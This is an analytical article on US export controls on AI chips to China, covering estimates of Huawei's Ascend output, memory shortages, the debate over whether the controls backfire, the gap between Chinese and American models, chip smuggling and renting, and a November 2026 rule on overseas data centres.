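Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Bloomberg's 1.6 million are dies, which at two per package would make about 800,000 accelerators. The forecasts for 2026 also differ because Patel and colleagues assumed Huawei would have to use HBM. They knew it could switch to slower memory but considered that unsuitable for leading models. Huawei apparently did switch for about half of its 2026 output.

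Epoch AI reached its figure by working out where the memory for each chip could come from:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

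Epoch AI's total matches the 1.5 million that the Wall Street Journal reports Huawei expects to ship. The split between sources of memory is less certain, especially for smuggling, which Epoch AI inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls highly speculative. But its estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM is close to what Patel and colleagues had forecast a year earlier, so most of the difference between the two totals comes from other memory.

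### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is about 6.75 times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers, which developers often use to run finished models.

Huawei's chip compares better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. These ratios are rough because the price of the 950DT is a guess.

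Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips through one fast network, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72. A system for 8,192 chips is due in late 2026. Data crossing it will have to pass through several layers of switches, so performance will depend heavily on how well software keeps related work on nearby chips.

Software is another weakness. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Comparisons based on specifications therefore probably overstate how well Ascends perform.

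Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 chip output will equal that of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and below about 6% even at the end of the estimate's range most favourable to Huawei.

### Yield and memory

Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller to improve yield. Each chip has two dies, which measure about 665 mm² each in the 910C and about 400 mm² each in the 950. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the figure SemiAnalysis heard for SMIC in 2023, the yield formula predicts that 39% of the larger dies would work, compared with 57% of the smaller ones. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware reported a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC.

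Even so, SMIC is no longer the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to make 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calculated that a small share of these would yield more than a million Ascend dies. Huawei competes for those wafers with companies such as the Chinese chip designer Cambricon, which Tom's Hardware says is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories in Shenzhen.

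Memory is the tighter limit. In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC, which Patel and colleagues took as a sign of this. CXMT was devoting only about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

The shortage has affected the design of the 950. A chip running an AI model first processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of computing, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which requires reading the model from memory repeatedly. Huawei aims the 950PR, which has slower memory, at the first stage and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth.

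Huawei calls both kinds of memory its own HBM and has not named a manufacturer. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If so, even an estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM for 2026 may be too high. Prices also suggest a severe shortage. Chinese chipmakers that buy HBM on the grey market typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere do, according to TrendForce, and several have raised the prices of their accelerators.

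Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and that ratio could fall to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period, because its chips are improving faster. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which was released in late 2024.

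## Do the controls slow Chinese AI or speed up self-reliance?

In August 2024 *Foreign Policy* published an interview with Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the export controls. Sceptics argued that the controls had pushed China to build its own chip industry faster, and they cited Huawei's phone as evidence. Raimondo knew this argument, and answered that there were doubts about whether China could make chips like the phone's at scale, and that China still lagged behind the United States in AI. Both answers described China's position in 2024, but the sceptics were more worried about its future progress.

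Wright (2024) replied that same week in the NonZero newsletter with *Has Biden's Chip-War Chief Met Her Match?*, pointing to Huawei's coming Ascend 910C. The chip would easily beat the H20 if it matched Nvidia's H100, as Huawei said it did. The example turned out to be weaker than it looked, because the chip relied on foreign dies and memory.

Wright's other objections don't depend on how good Huawei's chips are. The controls cause friction with allies whose companies lose sales. They make it harder to talk to China about international rules for AI. And because they stop China from buying TSMC's best chips, they give it less to lose from a war over Taiwan, which would probably disable TSMC's factories.

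Raimondo seemed to concede a lot four months later. She told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS Act, a $53 billion programme of support for American chipmaking and research, "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch, 2024).

Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security under Raimondo, explained the remark in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. They both believed the controls would work only for a limited time, because China would spend heavily to get around them. Estevez called export controls "a time-based tool" and said they stop being useful once China can make something as good. On this reading, Raimondo meant that the controls could not win the race alone, and she could still have thought that they slow China down.

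### How the controls could backfire

The backfire argument has four steps:

1. The controls take away a foreign product, such as an Nvidia chip or an American etching machine.
2. Chinese companies that preferred the foreign product buy from a local supplier instead, even if its product is worse.
3. The local supplier earns money for research and learns from the faults that customers find.
4. Its product improves until some customers would keep buying it even if foreign sales resumed. The United States then loses both the sales and the leverage.

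Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge made this case about chipmaking machines in a podcast that Wright quotes. Before October 2022, Chinese factories could buy the best American, Japanese and Dutch tools, which "to some degree held back Chinese toolmakers". Since then, Triolo said, hundreds of Chinese companies have coordinated more closely, with Huawei organising much of the work. The third step matters especially for these companies because a toolmaker needs a working factory to find and fix problems, and a factory manager has little reason to risk wafers on an unproven machine while a proven one is for sale.

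For AI chips, the equivalent obstacle is software. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to another chip takes a lot of work. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), argued that Nvidia's advantage would weaken once Chinese developers had done that work for domestic chips.

Steinfeld (2025) wrote in a New York University law journal that China might develop technology in directions that the United States cannot control. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a "whole-of-nation effort" to end dependence on Western chip technology.

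Some spending figures fit the argument. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reported that Chinese investment in chips fell slightly in early 2025 while spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53%. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that earlier worries about advanced chips had eased. Ren said a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, thought 2028 was possible for older chips and packaging but "not credible" for the most advanced chips.

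Triolo said that "in some sense, of course, the controls have been successful," because China's chip industry was not yet close to a full recovery. But he said they had also "massively incentivized" Chinese companies to overcome the bottlenecks.

### Would China have done it anyway?

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Estevez said China would have put "a blinding effort" into it whatever Washington did. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, made a similar argument for Perry World House in June 2026. Beijing had recently told data centre operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to get half their tools from Chinese makers. Bresnick expected this support to continue even if Washington relaxed the controls, because China knows the United States could cut off supplies again.

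This reply is convincing about what the Chinese government wants, but less so about how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the controls. China had state funds and targets for years while its factories kept buying foreign tools. Bresnick's point about distrust also partly supports the critics, because the controls caused much of that distrust. It suggests that relaxing the controls now would not undo the damage they have done.

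One way to separate the two explanations is to compare products that the controls cover with products that they don't. Both kinds get state support, but only the covered products lose their foreign competitors. If Chinese suppliers gain customers much faster where the controls apply, the controls are probably part of the reason. The machines that join stacked dies provide slight evidence that they are. The controls don't cover most of these machines, and Chinese factories have been buying more from the Dutch company Besi. But this is only one product, and China had few alternatives of its own to begin with.

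Another way to judge is to look at what China does when the US loosens the controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, a better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Beijing reportedly discouraged state-linked companies from using it. According to Bresnick, the Chinese government still had not approved imports in June 2026. Officials were telling AI labs to run finished models on Chinese chips, but were considering allowing H200s for advanced research.

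Nvidia nevertheless shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation data centre products, which include the H200, to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026. Chinese companies were clearly still willing to buy Nvidia chips when they could get them, as the backfire argument predicts. But Beijing's reluctance supports the reply, because it protected local chipmakers from a competitor that Washington was ready to let in. The test also came late, because by 2026 several years of controls had already shaped what the companies and the government wanted.

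### Less computing power now, more capacity later

The controls can both slow Chinese AI and speed up self-reliance, because the two effects happen at different times. A lab that cannot buy Nvidia chips loses computing power immediately. The extra money and experience that Huawei or a toolmaker gains may take years to produce better chips.

A rough comparison of Huawei with Nvidia suggests that the controls have reduced China's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, which is a generous assumption for the backfire argument, China has still lost out if they stopped it from buying more than that share of Nvidia's output. Counting Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers would raise the 4% figure somewhat. But Chinese companies bought about a million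 H20s in 2024, when they could get only a weakened chip, so it seems very likely that they would have bought more than 4% of Nvidia's output in a free market.

The balance could reverse if Chinese output grew much faster than Nvidia's for several years. The shortage of Chinese high-bandwidth memory makes that unlikely before 2029.

How much a stronger Chinese chip industry would matter depends partly on when AI matters most. Someone who expects the decisive advances within a few years has good reason to value a delay even if China's chip industry ends up stronger, but someone who expects the competition to last for decades should worry more about that industry. Rasser accepts that an independent China would be riskier but doubts that the United States could have kept it dependent. He cares most about how the United States and its allies use the time they gain from the controls.

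### How far behind are Chinese models?

If the controls slow Chinese AI, the effect might show up in the models. The easiest Chinese models to compare are open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

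Other measurements are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection is fragile because following other developers quickly is easier than overtaking them.

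The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warned against using a single set of benchmarks to measure the gap over its whole history, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. But they found that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

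A gap of three months is small, and it counts against the expectation that the controls would keep China years behind. Estevez says the administration never expected a huge gap and wanted only to keep it as large as possible. That claim is easier to make in hindsight, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that the 2022 rules would deprive China of the computing power to train AI at scale.

Still, the gap is a poor measure of what the controls do. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that advancing AI takes more and more computing power, while reaching any given level takes less as methods improve. A company with fewer chips can therefore follow closely without being able to lead. Benchmark scores also don't show how many customers a company can serve, which depends heavily on its supply of chips. Chips aren't the only thing that determines the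 gap, since Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants, yet its open model is further behind than Moonshot's.

The Business Times provided more direct evidence in November 2026, when it reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. This is a forecast about one company, but it suggests that one of China's best labs cannot simply replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. It also suggests that the small gap in December 2026 depended partly on American chips.

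### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

Chinese labs never completely lost access to those chips. Some companies bought them through smugglers. The Cipher Brief describes a ring that reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips in 2024 and sent them to Malaysia, with Chinese customers as the final buyers. Estevez thought smuggling was too small to matter much, "a little drip here, a little drip there", though he said his former bureau's 175 or so enforcement officers were too few to stop it.

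Events later in 2026 made that view harder to hold. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Nvidia certified it as a provider in November 2023, three weeks after the United States barred AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Its suppliers didn't need a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

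Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, sees "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia. Investigators have not yet established what the company knew or how many chips reached China. Without that number, nobody can say with much confidence how much computing power Chinese labs have.

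Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia chips could also get around the controls legally by renting access to them in Malaysia or Singapore. Bresnick writes that ByteDance and Alibaba trained leading models this way. Estevez considered this a greater risk than smuggling.

All this makes it hard to judge the controls by results. A strong Chinese model could mean that good engineers can manage without the best chips, and so the controls achieve little, or that the engineers had the best chips all along, and stricter controls might achieve a great deal. DeepSeek's R1, the model that surprised American investors in January 2025, is consistent with both explanations. Its developers worked around the limits of the H800, but they still relied on an Nvidia chip, which could be legally exported to China until October 2023. A clearer test would be a leading model trained only on Chinese chips.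 Zhipu, another Chinese company, had released a model trained on domestic chips by June 2026, though one model does not show that China has enough of those chips.

Licensed sales ended in November 2026, at least for now. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping Hopper products to China and expected no data centre revenue from the country in the next quarter. Its board also set up a committee to oversee export compliance. Chen estimated that Chinese companies could keep their current services running for six to 12 months with the H20s and H200s they already had. Training the next generation of large models would be harder, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months.

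### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A new US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers the renting of chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a licence if it knows that controlled AI chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies anywhere in the world, and to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

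"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the same measure of speed multiplied by bit length that the 2022 rules used. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750

That allows ordinary business use and small experiments, but not training a leading model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites, because the rule treats data centres that work together as one. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

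The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. And it makes it harder for chip designers with Chinese owners to have AI chips made at foreign foundries, as Huawei had done through Sophgo.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said it would stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical chips. McGuire agrees that it closes a major loophole. Bresnick had argued in June that strict controls would add little to China's push for self-sufficiency, which was already under way, but would hold back its AI development. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argued that Washington cannot credibly claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

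China's commerce ministry objected that the measures undermine market rules and disrupt supply chains. Chen said longer licensing could delay data centre projects serving customers in Southeast Asia and Latin America. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data centre projects "contestable", which matters to operators who believed they were following the law. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that this had never happened before with a BIS rule.

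The backfire argument also applies here, since labs that can no longer rent Nvidia chips will want more chips from Huawei. But Huawei is short of memory and cannot quickly make many more Ascends, so for the next year or two the extra demand will probably raise prices more than output. Higher prices would still give Chinese chipmakers more money to invest, so the rule could strengthen them later even if it leaves Chinese labs with less computing power in 2027.

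Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would ban the sale to China of all of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips. McGuire expected it to pass by the end of 2026. Sanders considers controls on chipmaking equipment the most important way to stop China from building a competitive AI chip industry. Estevez dislikes the bill because it would impose American rules on allies instead of negotiating with them. The ban would also leave Chinese factories with no foreign supplier of new advanced lithography machines, which would give China's own lithography companies the guaranteed customers they have lacked.
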